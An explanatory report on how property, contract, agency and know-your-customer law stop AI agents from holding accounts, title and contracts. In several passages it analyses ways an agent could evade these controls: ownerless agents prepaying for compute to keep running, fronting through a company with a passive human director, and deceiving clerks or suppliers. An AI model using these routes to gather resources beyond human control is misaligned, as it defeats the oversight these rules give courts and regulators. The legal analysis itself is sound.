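# Legal barriers that stop AI agents from holding accounts, title and contracts

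## Legal persons, and what it means for a rule to bind an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as buying a plane ticket or signing up for a web service, with little or no human direction. No legal system is known to let an AI agent own property, open a bank account or make a contract in its own name. Those powers belong to legal persons, meaning human beings and registered bodies, such as companies, that the law treats as able to hold rights and duties. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) found that courts and legislatures class AI systems as objects, like cars and dogs, wherever they have ruled on the matter. Four US states have passed laws to preserve that classification, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*. Argentina's president has proposed companies that AI systems would run without human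 employees, a plan the lawyers Forrest and Caravello discuss in *The Personhood Predicament* (2026).

The exclusion matters because an AI agent with goals of its own would need money, computing power or other resources to pursue them, as an AI Frontiers article points out. If it cannot hold assets in its own name, it depends on people who can. A court can order those people to close an account or shut down a server, and a regulator can fine them. The same article also uses this need for resources to argue against banning AI personhood too early, because a judge could directly threaten assets that an AI system owned, for instance by cutting off its access to computing power. Both arguments depend largely on whether the present rules keep assets out of an AI agent's control or only require a human name on the paperwork.

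### What a legal person can do

Lawyers often describe legal personality as a bundle of powers. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, lists the usual ones: owning property, acquiring rights and owing obligations, entering contracts, and suing or being sued in one's own name. These powers depend on one another. For example, Visa Kurki's *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (2019) observes that an AI could be made liable for the harm it causes only if it could own property, since otherwise it would have nothing to pay with.

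Legal capacity is the power to change one's own legal position, for example by making a contract that a court will enforce. Title is legally recognised ownership, as distinct from possession or control. Someone who rents a car controls it during the rental, but the rental firm keeps the title. An AI agent that holds the password to an online account also has control without title, but unlike the renter, it has no contract.

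Not every legal person has the full set of legal rights and powers. A baby can inherit a house and own it as fully as an adult, but someone else has to manage it. US law also restricts minors, and adults who lack mental capacity, from making certain contracts. The online essay *Legal Personhood Contracts Part 1* gives the usual reason, that nobody can assume they understand the duties they would be taking on. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a case about whether a machine can be an author, a US federal appeals court noted that married women in the nineteenth century could write books that qualified for copyright but could not own the copyright under the marriage law of the time.

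Unlike a child, a company has no body or mind, but it has nearly all the commercial powers of an adult. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) traces the idea of such a legal person to a 1250 commentary by Pope Innocent IV, which treated monasteries as fictional persons with certain rights. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs Be People Too* names the Dutch East India Company of 1602 as the first modern example. Such a company owns ships and owes debts in its own name. However, it traditionally acts through human beings, and its legal standing can be revoked. Alexander and colleagues note that a court can dissolve a company or look past it to the individuals involved.

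The same paper takes this view of more unusual legal persons, such as the New Zealand river and the Indian temples that appear in most discussions of AI personhood. It argues that the law in those cases has really given a group of human caretakers powers and duties concerning the river or the idol. A river therefore acts only through these people, unlike an AI agent, which can act by itself but has no standing.

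In a trust, one person, the trustee, holds title to property and must use it for the benefit of someone else, the beneficiary. An ordinary trust is not a legal person in English and American law, so the trustee, rather than the trust, owns the property, signs documents and sues. Putting assets in trust for the use of an AI system would therefore still require a trustee. In 1992, the legal scholar Lawrence Solum asked whether an AI could be the trustee. According to *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against AI personhood, Solum considered companies as a precedent and rejected the comparison because companies still seemed to require the rights and property of human beings.

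### "Agent" in law and in software

Lawyers and programmers use the word "agent" for different things. In computer science, an agent is software that perceives its surroundings and selects actions to meet an objective. Desai and Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, describe such software as a tool that extends what its user can do. In law, an agent is a person. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law, defines agency as a relationship in which the agent and the principal both consent to the agent acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control.

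The principal is the person or company the agent acts for, and the law treats the agent's acts as the principal's. A sales representative who signs an order within her authority commits her employer to it. Authority extends beyond the literal instruction to whatever the agent could reasonably believe the principal meant. Desai and Riedl imagine an assistant who is told only that an urgent document must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. If the assistant picks a $150 courier over a $75 postal service, the employer probably has to pay.

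Software fits agency law badly because it cannot consent to a relationship, and the threat of damages or lost pay does not deter it as it does human agents. The *Restatement* states that a computer program "is not capable of acting as a principal or an agent". Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports this as the apparent consensus, though some scholars dispute it, and suggests that the case for applying agency law might grow stronger as systems become more autonomous.

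The mismatch puts anyone who contracts with an AI agent at a disadvantage. If a human agent hides that they are acting for a principal, agency law makes the agent personally liable on the contract, so the seller always has someone to sue. An AI agent has no assets and cannot be sued, so a seller who unknowingly deals with one can claim only against whichever person or company it turns out to have been acting for. That person or company is the AI agent's principal in a looser sense, without the mutual consent that agency law normally requires.

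### Status, gatekeeper and attribution rules

The rules that keep AI agents out of contracts, accounts and registers work in different ways, and it helps to separate them.

A status rule denies legal effect to an act because the actor is not a legal person. The Hangzhou Internet Court in China applied such a rule in January 2026. A user named Liang had asked a chatbot about a university, and the chatbot invented a campus. When Liang produced evidence of the error, the chatbot promised compensation and suggested a lawsuit. Gowling WLG's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* gives the promised amount as ¥100,000. Liang sued the developer for nearly ¥10,000 and lost. The court held that the AI "does not possess civil subject status" and so could not make a legally binding promise, according to the Chinese news site Sixth Tone.

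A gatekeeper rule requires an institution, such as a bank or a registry, to identify a person before serving them. For example, the Law Commission explains that under English company law, a company must register with the state and disclose the names of its directors and of the "people with significant control" over it to obtain limited liability, which protects shareholders from the company's debts. Although this requirement has nothing to do with AI, an AI agent trying to register its own company would have no suitable name to enter.

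An attribution rule treats what software does as the act of a person or company. Desai and Riedl recount that in 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that a discount was available. The airline refused to pay, arguing that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives". A tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument. A recent California statute has a similar effect in lawsuits over harm. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may no longer plead that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but can still raise other defences, such as that the harm was unforeseeable.

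Liang and the Air Canada customer both relied on what a chatbot told them, but only the Air Canada customer recovered anything. The cases arose in different legal systems and on different facts. The airline's customer service tool was describing the airline's own fares, while Liang's general chatbot was offering money that nobody had told it to offer. The status rule settled only that the chatbot itself owed Liang nothing. Whether anyone else did depended on attribution, and Liang's claim also failed on that point because the Hangzhou court found that the developer had not authorised the system to express intent on its behalf.

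### Who stands behind the agent

The effect of all these rules depends on the agent's relation to legal persons, and there are three situations to consider.

An AI agent usually has a known principal. In the Law Commission's example, a person tells an agent to plan and book a holiday. The agent chooses a destination, may negotiate with a hotel's own AI agent over the room, and pays. The bank card and the booking belong to the traveller, so the agent's lack of legal status hardly matters. The bank can check the traveller's identity, and if the agent books the wrong week, the hotel knows whom to charge. It remains uncertain how far the traveller must answer for choices that nobody foresaw.

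An agent may instead operate behind a company. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a hypothetical startup whose AI agents negotiate an intellectual property licence, sign a non-disclosure agreement, buy market data and sue when the data is not delivered. Under present law the startup would be the licensee and the claimant, so the agents would use its legal powers without holding any themselves. Forrest and Caravello take the idea further. Forrest supposes a company whose only asset is an AI model and which acts only through that model, and suggests that an AI might obtain legal personhood indirectly in this way. Somebody would still have to form the company, and a registry may ask who directs and controls it, although the registered name does not show whether that person makes any decisions.

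The hardest case is an agent with no principal. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for enforcing legal duties on AI agents in real time, says this can happen when someone sets up an agent to act on its own behalf, or when an agent outlives its principal or becomes detached from them. Under the proposed system, a registry would refuse an agent of unclear ownership, and a detached agent would lose its authority when its credentials expired. For now, a program that has paid for its server in advance may keep running after its owner has died or lost interest. It may still legally have an owner, since software and money pass to heirs or creditors like other property, but an heir who has never heard of the program does not control it.

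*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) proposes making ownerless agents legal persons, and compares them to ships, which a court can arrest and a plaintiff can sue. Courts have heard cases against ships, and in 1828 against 422 casks of wine, but Alexander and colleagues argue that such cases only let a court settle the rights of absent or unknown owners, and give the casks no standing. If they are right, the precedent would help a court seize what an ownerless agent controls, but would not give the agent the power to own it.

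### When a rule binds

Software owes no duties, so this report says a rule "binds" an AI agent when the agent cannot get the practical benefit of a legal form without a willing or deceived legal person. The practical benefit of holding title to a server, for example, is being able to use it. A willing person may be an employer, an enthusiast, or someone who rents out their name without asking questions. A deceived person may be a clerk who accepts forged papers or a freelancer who believes the client is human. Deception counts because the agent still depends on somebody who may find out and stop. However, a rule that can be evaded with a forged document is weak, and its strength depends on how carefully the institution checks.

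By this test, gatekeeper rules are the most likely to bind, because the gatekeeper can refuse the agent before it gets any benefit. For example, a company cannot be formed without an acceptable name. Attribution rules put pressure on the principal rather than binding the agent. The principal has reason to supervise the software because its mistakes will be expensive. These rules also supply the legal person that the agent lacks, which makes others more willing to deal with it. If there is no principal, a court has no one to attribute the agent's actions to.

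Status rules are harder to classify, because they often take effect only when somebody goes to court. If an AI agent pays in advance for a file and the seller sends it, it may never matter that the agent had no legal capacity to make a contract. It matters a lot if the file is worthless, or if the contract was for a year's service on credit.

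## Contracts made by software: US statutes, the UN model law and Quoine v B2C2

A contract needs at least two parties, but one of them can use a machine to make it. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a dispute over trades between computer programs, the Singapore Court of Appeal cited an old English ruling about a ticket machine. Lord Denning held that the machine's owner makes an offer by presenting it as ready to take money, and that the customer accepts by putting money in. The owner need not know that the customer exists. Statutes on electronic commerce apply much the same idea to computers. Most of their drafters had websites and automated ordering in mind, and courts will now have to apply these statutes to AI agents that choose what to buy and what to pay.

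### Software as a tool in US law

The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws drafted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) as a template for state legislation. The District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under the Act, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because the parties made it electronically. The parties must have agreed to deal electronically, but a court can infer this from their conduct. The Act leaves most other contract law unchanged.

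The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means "used independently to initiate an action or respond to electronic records" without review by an individual. According to the official comments, such a program is a tool, and whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results because the tool has no will of its own. This is consistent with the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, under which a computer program can be neither an agent nor a principal.

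The comments give the example of a carmaker whose computer orders parts from a supplier's computer, with no employee involved on either side. The contract comes about in this way:

1. The carmaker's computer receives information that falls within limits the carmaker has programmed, and sends an order.
2. The supplier's computer finds that the order falls within the supplier's own limits, confirms it and processes the shipment.
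3. Section 14 of the Act allows this exchange to form a contract. In the Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (2000), the rule applies "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions".
4. Section 9 attributes the order to the carmaker and the confirmation to the supplier, because a person's acts include what their electronic agent does.
5. Ordinary contract law settles the terms, a rule that appears in the Colorado Revised Statutes' *Automated transaction* section.

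The carmaker and the supplier are the parties, and either can sue the other. Under section 9, the computer's order has the same standing as one emailed by the carmaker, or by an employee with the carmaker's permission. According to the comments, the section prevents anyone from attributing the order to the machine.

The Act does not provide for a machine to be a party to a transaction. It defines a transaction as taking place "between two or more persons", and its list of persons covers individuals, companies, trusts, government agencies and other legal or commercial entities. An electronic signature also requires a person who intends to sign.

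The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule. Baker McKenzie explains that a contract cannot be denied legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Courts have to decide when an action is attributable to that person.

Cases in which an AI agent exceeds its instructions could be difficult to decide. Suppose a company tells its agent to spend at most $10,000 on office chairs, and the agent orders $50,000 worth. If a human employee had done this, a court would ask whether the company had given the seller reason to believe the employee could spend that much. If it had not, the company might escape the contract. The Act's comments treat an AI agent as a tool, which has no authority to exceed, so on their reasoning the company would probably owe the full $50,000. Baker McKenzie nevertheless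 expects ideas from agency law to matter. A court might then look at the permissions and credentials the company gave the AI agent, and at how the company presented the agent's authority to the seller.

The drafters foresaw part of this problem. They wrote in their 1999 comments that AI might one day allow electronic agents to act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and invited courts to interpret the definition accordingly. They did not say whether attribution should change as well.

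The Act gives some protection against errors, but mainly to humans dealing with someone else's software. A shopper who types 1,000 instead of 100 can undo the order if the seller's system gave no chance to correct the mistake. The shopper must also report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them. The rule covers an error "made by the individual", so it does not clearly apply if the shopper's own AI agent orders 1,000 by mistake. The shopper may then have to rely on the general law of mistake.

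US courts have had little opportunity to settle these points. Baker McKenzie reported in June 2026 that few US laws or judgments mention AI agents. The main ruling it describes is about website access. An online marketplace sued the developer of an AI browsing agent that had entered password-protected pages through customers' accounts while appearing to be a human visitor. A district court ordered the developer to stop and rejected the argument that an agent necessarily inherits its user's permission to enter the site. The order was on hold pending an appeal. If the ruling stands, a shopper who accepts responsibility for an agent's purchases may still be unable to use it on the site of a seller that objects.

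### The UN model law and unexpected orders

UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that drafts model commercial laws, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. The General Assembly recommended it to governments that December. A model law has no legal force until a country enacts it, and the official guide to this one (UNCITRAL, 2025) names no country that has done so. The guide reports that more than 90 states had enacted UNCITRAL's 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce, which the new law supplements.

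Much like the US statutes, the model law provides that a contract is not invalid solely because no human reviewed the steps that formed it. It expressly covers both deterministic systems, which always give the same output for the same input, and non-deterministic ones, whose output may vary. Its drafters avoided calling any system "autonomous" or its output a "decision" because either word might imply that software has a will of its own. The guide describes automated systems as tools without legal personality.

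Article 7 lets the parties agree on a procedure for attributing a system's actions, for example by accepting a trading platform's rules. If they have not, an action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". The guide explains this as the person with the strongest link to the action. A court may consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, who benefited and what is usual in the trade. The user need not have known about the particular action. When someone rents a shopping agent from a technology company, these factors will usually point to the shopper.

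Article 7 also prevents a user from denying responsibility for an action solely because it was unexpected. Article 8, which countries may leave out, softens this. The other party cannot rely on an action if two conditions hold:

- the user could not reasonably have expected it
- the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it

The guide's starting principle is that whoever uses an automated system for trade bears the risk of its output. But if a village bakery's AI agent orders 40 tonnes of flour instead of 40 kilograms, a mill that has supplied the bakery for years could not hold it to the order, because the mill should realise that something has gone wrong. A new supplier that knows nothing about the bakery might be able to enforce the order.

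Under the guide, the first condition concerns the particular action, so a user who knows that AI agents are unpredictable can still meet it. The bakery meets it if it could not have expected an order for 40 tonnes of flour. The parties can also agree to exclude Article 8, and a platform that wants its trades to be final may well require this.

### Quoine v B2C2: 13 trades at 250 times the market price

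In the Singapore case, Quoine v B2C2, both sides left the price to software and the result was absurd. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. B2C2, an English company, traded there using software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost alone. The software based its prices on the best orders already on the exchange. Boonen knew it would stop working if it found too few orders, so he gave it a fallback price for selling one cryptocurrency, ether, for another, bitcoin. He started with a very high figure, reduced it to 50 bitcoin per ether, and settled on 10.

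On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make matching changes to its own trading program. The program could no longer read prices from other exchanges and stopped placing new orders in this market. Because Quoine did about 98% of the market-making on the exchange, constantly placing buy and sell orders so that customers had someone to trade with, hardly any orders were left by 19 April. From those few orders, Quoine's system calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it. The system automatically bought ether on their behalf at the best available price, which was soon B2C2's fallback price.

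B2C2 sold 309.2518 ether for 3,092.517116 bitcoin in 13 trades. It received 9.99999 or 10 bitcoin for each ether when the market rate was about 0.04. At the market rate, the ether would have sold for roughly 12 bitcoin. The two buyers did not have enough bitcoin to pay, so their accounts went negative. Quoine discovered the trades the next day and cancelled them, although its terms described filled orders as irreversible, and B2C2 sued.

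The Singapore Court of Appeal held, by four to one, that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2. Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) notes that the majority included the Chief Justice of Singapore and a former Chief Justice of Australia. The majority found that B2C2 had made valid contracts with the two buyers, each formed when one algorithm accepted the other's offer. None of the parties knew in advance that the trades would happen or at what price, but they had chosen to trade through algorithms and were content to accept the results.

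Quoine argued that the buyers had made a mistake that invalidated the contracts. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other party actually knew this. Courts can also set a contract aside under equity, a body of rules that allows judges to relieve unfairness, if the other party behaved unconscionably and knew, or ought to have known, of the mistake.

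The majority rejected this defence for two reasons. First, it held that the buyers had not been mistaken about a term, because both sides' programs had produced the price exactly as designed. Their mistake was to assume that Quoine's exchange would work properly. Second, the majority found that B2C2 neither knew nor should have known of any mistake. B2C2's software had no knowledge in the legal sense, so the judges looked at Boonen's knowledge from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. They asked whether he knew, or ought to have known, that an offer at the fallback price "would only ever be accepted by a party operating under a mistake", and whether he meant to exploit that mistake. The trial judge had found that Boonen chose the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and that he thought it unlikely anyone would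 ever trade at that price. The trial judge called the choice opportunistic but not sinister, and the majority accepted that finding.

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, agreed that the buyers had not been mistaken about a term, but would have set the trades aside in equity. He objected that the majority's test was almost impossible to meet, because Boonen would have needed either to foresee this particular breakdown or to believe that every possible trade at 10 bitcoin must be a mistake. Mance, who described computers as "outworkers, not overlords", would instead have asked what Boonen would have thought if he had known the circumstances of the trades. The answer was plain from an email Boonen sent Quoine the next morning, with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently".

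The majority replied that the parties had committed themselves to trades they would not see beforehand and had not bargained for a right to review them. A court that gave them "another last look" would be rewriting that arrangement. The objection has some force, since traders need to know whether the coins they have just bought are theirs to resell. B2C2's software had sold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. Mance answered that equity can refuse to undo a trade when doing so would harm an innocent third party.

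### When nobody chose the price

The majority's test relies on B2C2's software being deterministic. The judges could trace the price of 10 bitcoin to the man who had typed it in and ask why he did so. They did not rule on other kinds of software. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further for AI that could be "said to have a mind of its own".

Whether a program is deterministic may matter less than whether a person chose the result. A language model can in principle be run so that it always gives the same answer to the same input, but its developers still cannot predict that answer. An AI agent built on such a model may negotiate a price that nobody chose. The model's developers do not know about the deal, and the user may know only that the agent is trying to buy something.

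A court could still apply the majority's test to the user, because the judges also counted what "the person running the algorithm" learned before the contract formed. The test would cover a user who tells an agent to look for pricing errors, but it could easily miss one who only asks for a good deal. For example, an agent might find a $1,500 laptop on sale for $15, record in its working notes that the seller has probably left out two zeros, and buy 200. No human on the buyer's side would know about the mistake. The user might keep the laptops unless the court treated the agent's notes as the user's knowledge or decided that the user should have been watching.

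Mance's approach handles this case more easily. A court would ask what the user would have thought on seeing the order, and anyone would have recognised a mistake. The test works the same way whether or not the software follows fixed rules. Article 8 of the model law could lead to a similar result if the seller's own software had set the price. But it does not specify when the other party must have known that the action was unexpected, so the disagreement between Mance and the majority about timing could recur.

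UNCITRAL considered a general rule for establishing the state of mind of someone who uses an automated system. One suggestion was to look at the system's design and the circumstances in which the user put it into operation. The drafters left the question to judges because national laws and possible situations varied too much.

Businesses can avoid some of this uncertainty by agreeing in advance who bears the loss from a surprising order. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains standard terms drafted for the European Law Institute, which develops proposals for law reform. The May 2026 version was a working draft that the institute had not approved. In 2025, the institute adopted model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts. Standard terms like these apply only if a person or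 company on each side has agreed to them.

### An agent with no principal

All the rules above attribute software's actions to somebody, such as the company in whose name an agent signs. They are harder to apply to an agent with no principal.

A court would probably begin by looking for a person anyway. *Are Contracts Made by AI Agents Legally Enforceable?* (Hoppe, 2026) starts from the premise that American commercial law traces every significant economic act to a person or a recognised entity. Someone who gives an agent money and leaves it to act on its own has at least deployed it, which is one of the factors in the UN guide. The comments to the US Act refer to the person "operating or programing the machine", which might also describe them. But they no longer control the agent and gain nothing from its purchases. How a court would weigh these facts is uncertain, but an unpaid supplier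 would have a strong incentive to argue that the person who launched the agent should pay.

If the court finds no person behind the agent, there is probably no contract. The US Act would not apply, because a transaction under it requires two or more persons. Common-law principles give the same result, because the usual American definition of an agreement, quoted in the comments to the Act, also requires assent by at least two persons. Neither the agent nor the supplier can then sue the other.

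The Law Commission's 2025 discussion paper warned of a wider gap, in which "no natural or legal person is liable" for what an AI system does, according to PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges*. One possible response is to make some AI systems legal persons. Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality* reports that the Commission thinks no present system clearly warrants this, but that lawmakers are likely to consider it more often if the technology advances quickly. The paper makes no proposals for reform, according to the Law Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and the Law* web page. A planned project on product liability will consider AI, but that law mainly concerns harm from defective products and may do little for an unpaid supplier.

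A supplier who has already received the agent's money is in a stronger position. The main risk is that a person will claim the money. In Quoine, the valid contracts between B2C2 and the buyers would have blocked any claim to recover the bitcoin as unjust enrichment, the legal name for a gain that the recipient ought to give back. Without a contract, that obstacle is gone, but the claimant would still have to show that the supplier gained at the claimant's expense and that the gain was unjust. An heir of the agent's dead owner or the victim of a theft that funded the agent might try this. If the supplier has honestly delivered what the money was for, an heir may find it difficult to show that the gain was unjust.

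If no such person exists, the supplier can in practice keep the money, because nobody can bring a claim. The same is true if the supplier takes the payment and delivers nothing.

### Bargains that work without a court

A contract that no court would enforce can still have effects. The comments to the US Act give the example of a buyer who insures goods bought under an unenforceable contract. The insurer cannot refuse to pay on the ground that the buyer does not own them. Both sides in that example are legal persons. An ownerless agent is not, so it cannot expect even this protection, but it can still hand over money and receive something in return.

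Martin (2025), in *Legal Personhood*, discusses AIXBT, a language model that controls an account on the social network X and can send cryptocurrency by posting commands. It has already tipped other users, and Martin presumes that it could pay for goods and services in the same way. He also imagines a trusted third party holding the model's money and releasing it when the other side has done its part. The model could sign with a cryptographic key. Martin, too, thinks the model's legal status matters only if a dispute reaches a court.

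An agent without legal status can limit its losses in advance. It can pay for computing power by the hour, so that a dishonest supplier can steal only an hour's payment, or it can pay after delivery if the supplier is willing to take the risk. It can return to reliable suppliers, who have a reason to stay reliable if they want more business. Having a third party hold the money also helps, but the agent cannot sue if the third party steals it.

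These methods work best for small purchases that both sides complete quickly. They do not help with loans or warranties, whose value depends on being able to enforce them later. By paying in advance, an ownerless agent could still buy a great deal, including the computing power it needs to keep running, provided a supplier will serve it without asking who it is. By this report's test, contract law is therefore a barrier to such an agent mainly when it needs credit or a remedy.

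The Quoine case also shows how much power the keeper of the records has. B2C2 had valid contracts and the bitcoin was already in its account, but Quoine ran the exchange and was able to take the bitcoin back by changing the entries. B2C2 had to sue, and almost three years after the trades it had won on liability but the courts had not yet assessed its damages. The trial judge had refused to order Quoine to hand over the bitcoin itself, because the price had risen so much that this would have caused Quoine substantial hardship. An ownerless AI agent in B2C2's place would have lost the bitcoin and had no claim.

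Some scholars have looked to Roman law for a remedy for the other party. A Roman master could set aside a fund, called a *peculium*, for a slave to trade with. The slave ran the business independently, and the fund backed the slave's transactions. Martin describes several proposals to treat AI systems similarly. Claudio Novelli, Giorgio Bongiovanni and Giovanni Sartor suggest that the law could limit the liability of a system's owners and users to the resources they commit to it, which might gradually turn the system into a legal person. Diana Mocanu would add technical certification and perhaps compulsory insurance.

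These proposals would generally need legislation. Martin thinks a court might reach the same result without it, by reasoning that software which trades must have some legal personality, but the US Act weighs against that reasoning because it attributes a program's trades to a person. A *peculium* also needs an owner to provide the fund, so it would suit a company that wants to limit its losses from an AI agent better than an agent that has no owner.

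## Bank accounts and the duty to identify the customer

An AI agent that pays in advance can buy things without legal status, but it needs money, and most money is held in bank accounts. A bank account is a contract under which the bank owes the customer the balance and promises to pay it out on the customer's instructions. A customer with a $5,000 balance therefore owns a $5,000 claim against the bank.

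Know-your-customer (KYC) rules oblige banks to establish who their customers are, before and during the relationship. Governments introduced these rules to stop criminals and terrorists from moving money under false names. The rules also stop an AI agent from opening an account in its own name, although they were not written with AI in mind.

### What a US bank must find out

The US rule, *Customer identification program requirements for banks* (eCFR), requires every bank to have written procedures that let it "form a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer". FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that fights financial crime, explains in its *Interagency Interpretive Guidance on Customer Identification Program Requirements* that the rule implements section 326 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001.

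Before opening an account, the bank must obtain the customer's name, address, identification number and, if the customer is human, date of birth. It must then verify the customer's identity within a reasonable time. The table compares what different applicants can provide.

| What the bank needs | Human being | Company | AI agent applying for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Own name | Registered name | A name that no official record supports |
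| Date of birth | Required | Not required | None |
| Address | Home or business street address | Principal place of business or other physical location | At best, the address of someone else's data centre |
| Identification number | Taxpayer number, or a passport or similar number for a foreigner | Taxpayer number, or official papers for a foreign business that has no number | None |
| Typical documents | Driving licence or passport | Articles of incorporation, business licence or partnership agreement | None |

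An AI agent can easily fill in a bank's application form, but no government has issued it an identification number or document, so any it enters must belong to somebody else or be false.

A bank can also verify a customer without documents. It may contact the applicant, compare their details with a credit bureau's file or a public database, ask other banks for references, or obtain a financial statement. An AI agent could hold a convincing telephone conversation, but a credit bureau would have no file on it and no other bank could give it a reference.

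If these checks fail, the bank's procedures must cover when to refuse an account, when to close an open one and when to report the matter to the authorities. The bank must also compare customers with any official list of suspected terrorists that the Treasury designates for this purpose, and keep the identifying information for five years after the account closes.

### Why the applicant must be a person

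The rule depends on how "customer" and "person" are defined. FindLaw's *Definitions* first defines a customer as "a person that opens a new account". eCFR's *General definitions* defines "person" as individuals, corporations, partnerships, trusts, associations, several other bodies, and "all entities cognizable as legal personalities".

An AI agent is none of the listed things, and the closing words cover only entities that the law already recognises. Whether an AI agent can be a customer under the banking rule therefore depends on whether other law gives it legal status. If a US state or a foreign country made some AI systems legal persons, those systems might count as persons under the rule as it is now worded. They would still need a physical address, an identification number and some official proof that they exist.

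The definition of "customer" also covers accounts opened for those who cannot open their own. If a parent opens an account for a child who lacks legal capacity, the parent is the customer. Likewise, an individual who opens an account for "an entity that is not a legal person, such as a civic club" is the customer. Someone might try to use this provision to open an account for an AI agent. It is unclear whether software is an "entity", but either way the person opening the account would be the customer, and the bank would have to identify them.

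Regulators could relax these requirements without a new statute. The rule allows a bank's federal regulator, with the Treasury Secretary's agreement, to exempt any bank or type of account. The regulator must consider whether the exemption fits the purposes of the anti-money-laundering laws and is consistent with sound banking. In June 2025, regulators used this power to let banks obtain a customer's taxpayer number from a third party instead of from the customer, as credit card issuers already could. The customer must still have a number. An exemption for accounts with no identifiable person behind them would be much harder to reconcile with the purposes of those laws.

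### When the customer is a company

A company can open an account in its own name, so an AI agent might operate behind one. The bank must then look for the company's beneficial owners, the human beings who ultimately own or control it. A separate FinCEN regulation, in force for banks since 2018, sets two tests:

- Ownership: the bank must identify every individual who owns 25% or more of the company, directly or indirectly.
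- Control: the bank must identify one individual with significant responsibility for managing or directing the company, such as its chief executive.

Suppose Ana owns 60% of a company, Ben owns 30%, Carla owns 10%, and Dev runs it. The bank must identify Ana, Ben and Dev. If ten people own 10% each, nobody meets the ownership test, but the bank still needs the name of someone who runs the company. If a trust owns 25% or more, the bank treats the trustee as the owner.

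The control test is the more important one for a company that an AI agent runs. Such a company might have no large shareholder, but the bank still needs to identify an individual who manages it, and the AI agent cannot be that individual. If the company names a human director who has promised never to interfere, the bank may have no way of knowing about the promise. The regulation generally allows the bank to rely on what the company reports about its owners and managers unless the bank knows of facts that cast doubt on the report. The bank verifies the director's identity but does not check whether the director makes the company's decisions.

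The same checks apply no matter who prepared the company's paperwork, so they would also apply to Aineko LLC, which an AI agent called Manfred reportedly formed.

The bank's duties continue after it opens the account. According to the eCFR, its anti-money-laundering programme must include ongoing monitoring for suspicious transactions and, when the risk warrants it, updating customer information, including the beneficial owners of company customers.

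FinCEN has recently reduced some of the related paperwork. Most small companies were due to report their beneficial owners directly to FinCEN under the Corporate Transparency Act. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States, leaving the duty mainly with foreign companies registered to do business there. In February 2026 it allowed banks to stop repeating the beneficial-owner check each time a company opens another account. A bank must still check when a company opens its first account, and again if the bank learns something that casts doubt on the earlier information.

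Neither change lets a company open its first account without naming a human. However, the March 2025 exemption makes the bank's check more important, because a small American company may now come to the bank without having reported its owners to any federal register. Under the February 2026 order, a bank could also take longer to notice that a company's human manager has left and that software now runs everything.

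### The European Union's rules from 2027

European Union directives already require banks to identify their customers, and each member state turns those directives into national law. Regulation 2024/1624, the new Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, will apply directly in every member state from 10 July 2027.

The regulation requires broadly the same information as the American rule. A human customer must give their names, place and date of birth, nationality and usual address. A company must give details including its legal form, registered office and the names of its legal representatives. A firm that cannot complete these checks must refuse the customer or end the relationship. The usual threshold for beneficial ownership is also 25%, although the regulation also covers people who control a company by other means. If a firm finds no beneficial owner, it must identify the company's senior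 managers.

The regulation also expressly bans anonymous accounts. The ban covers bank and payment accounts, safe-deposit boxes, crypto accounts held with a service provider, and any other account that allows the holder to remain anonymous. If an account belonged only to an AI agent, the bank might know the agent's model name and software version, but it could not complete the required identification, because the regulation recognises only human beings, legal entities, and trusts and similar arrangements as customers.

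EU law also goes further than the US rule when somebody acts for the customer. The firm must identify any person who claims to act on the customer's behalf and check that the person has authority to do so. Under the US rule, a bank collects information about the people who control a company's account, such as its signatories, only when it cannot verify the company in other ways. The EU duty concerns persons, so it does not clearly cover software that logs in with a customer's password. A bank might still ask who set the software up.

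### Accounts sold for AI agents

Several companies sell financial products for AI agents to use. Meow, a US financial technology company, offers agent banking. Ant International, the global payments arm of China's Ant Group, has a product named "Account for Agent", which dates from September 2026. These names suggest that the software holds the account.

An AI agent cannot legally own money held at a US bank. The bank's customer must be a person, so a human being or a company has to pass the identity checks and own the balance. The agent can then have whatever access the customer and the provider allow. For instance, a business might let its agent check balances and prepare payments, but require an employee to approve anything over $500. Ant International is based in Singapore, where the central bank imposes its own identification duties on banks and payment firms.

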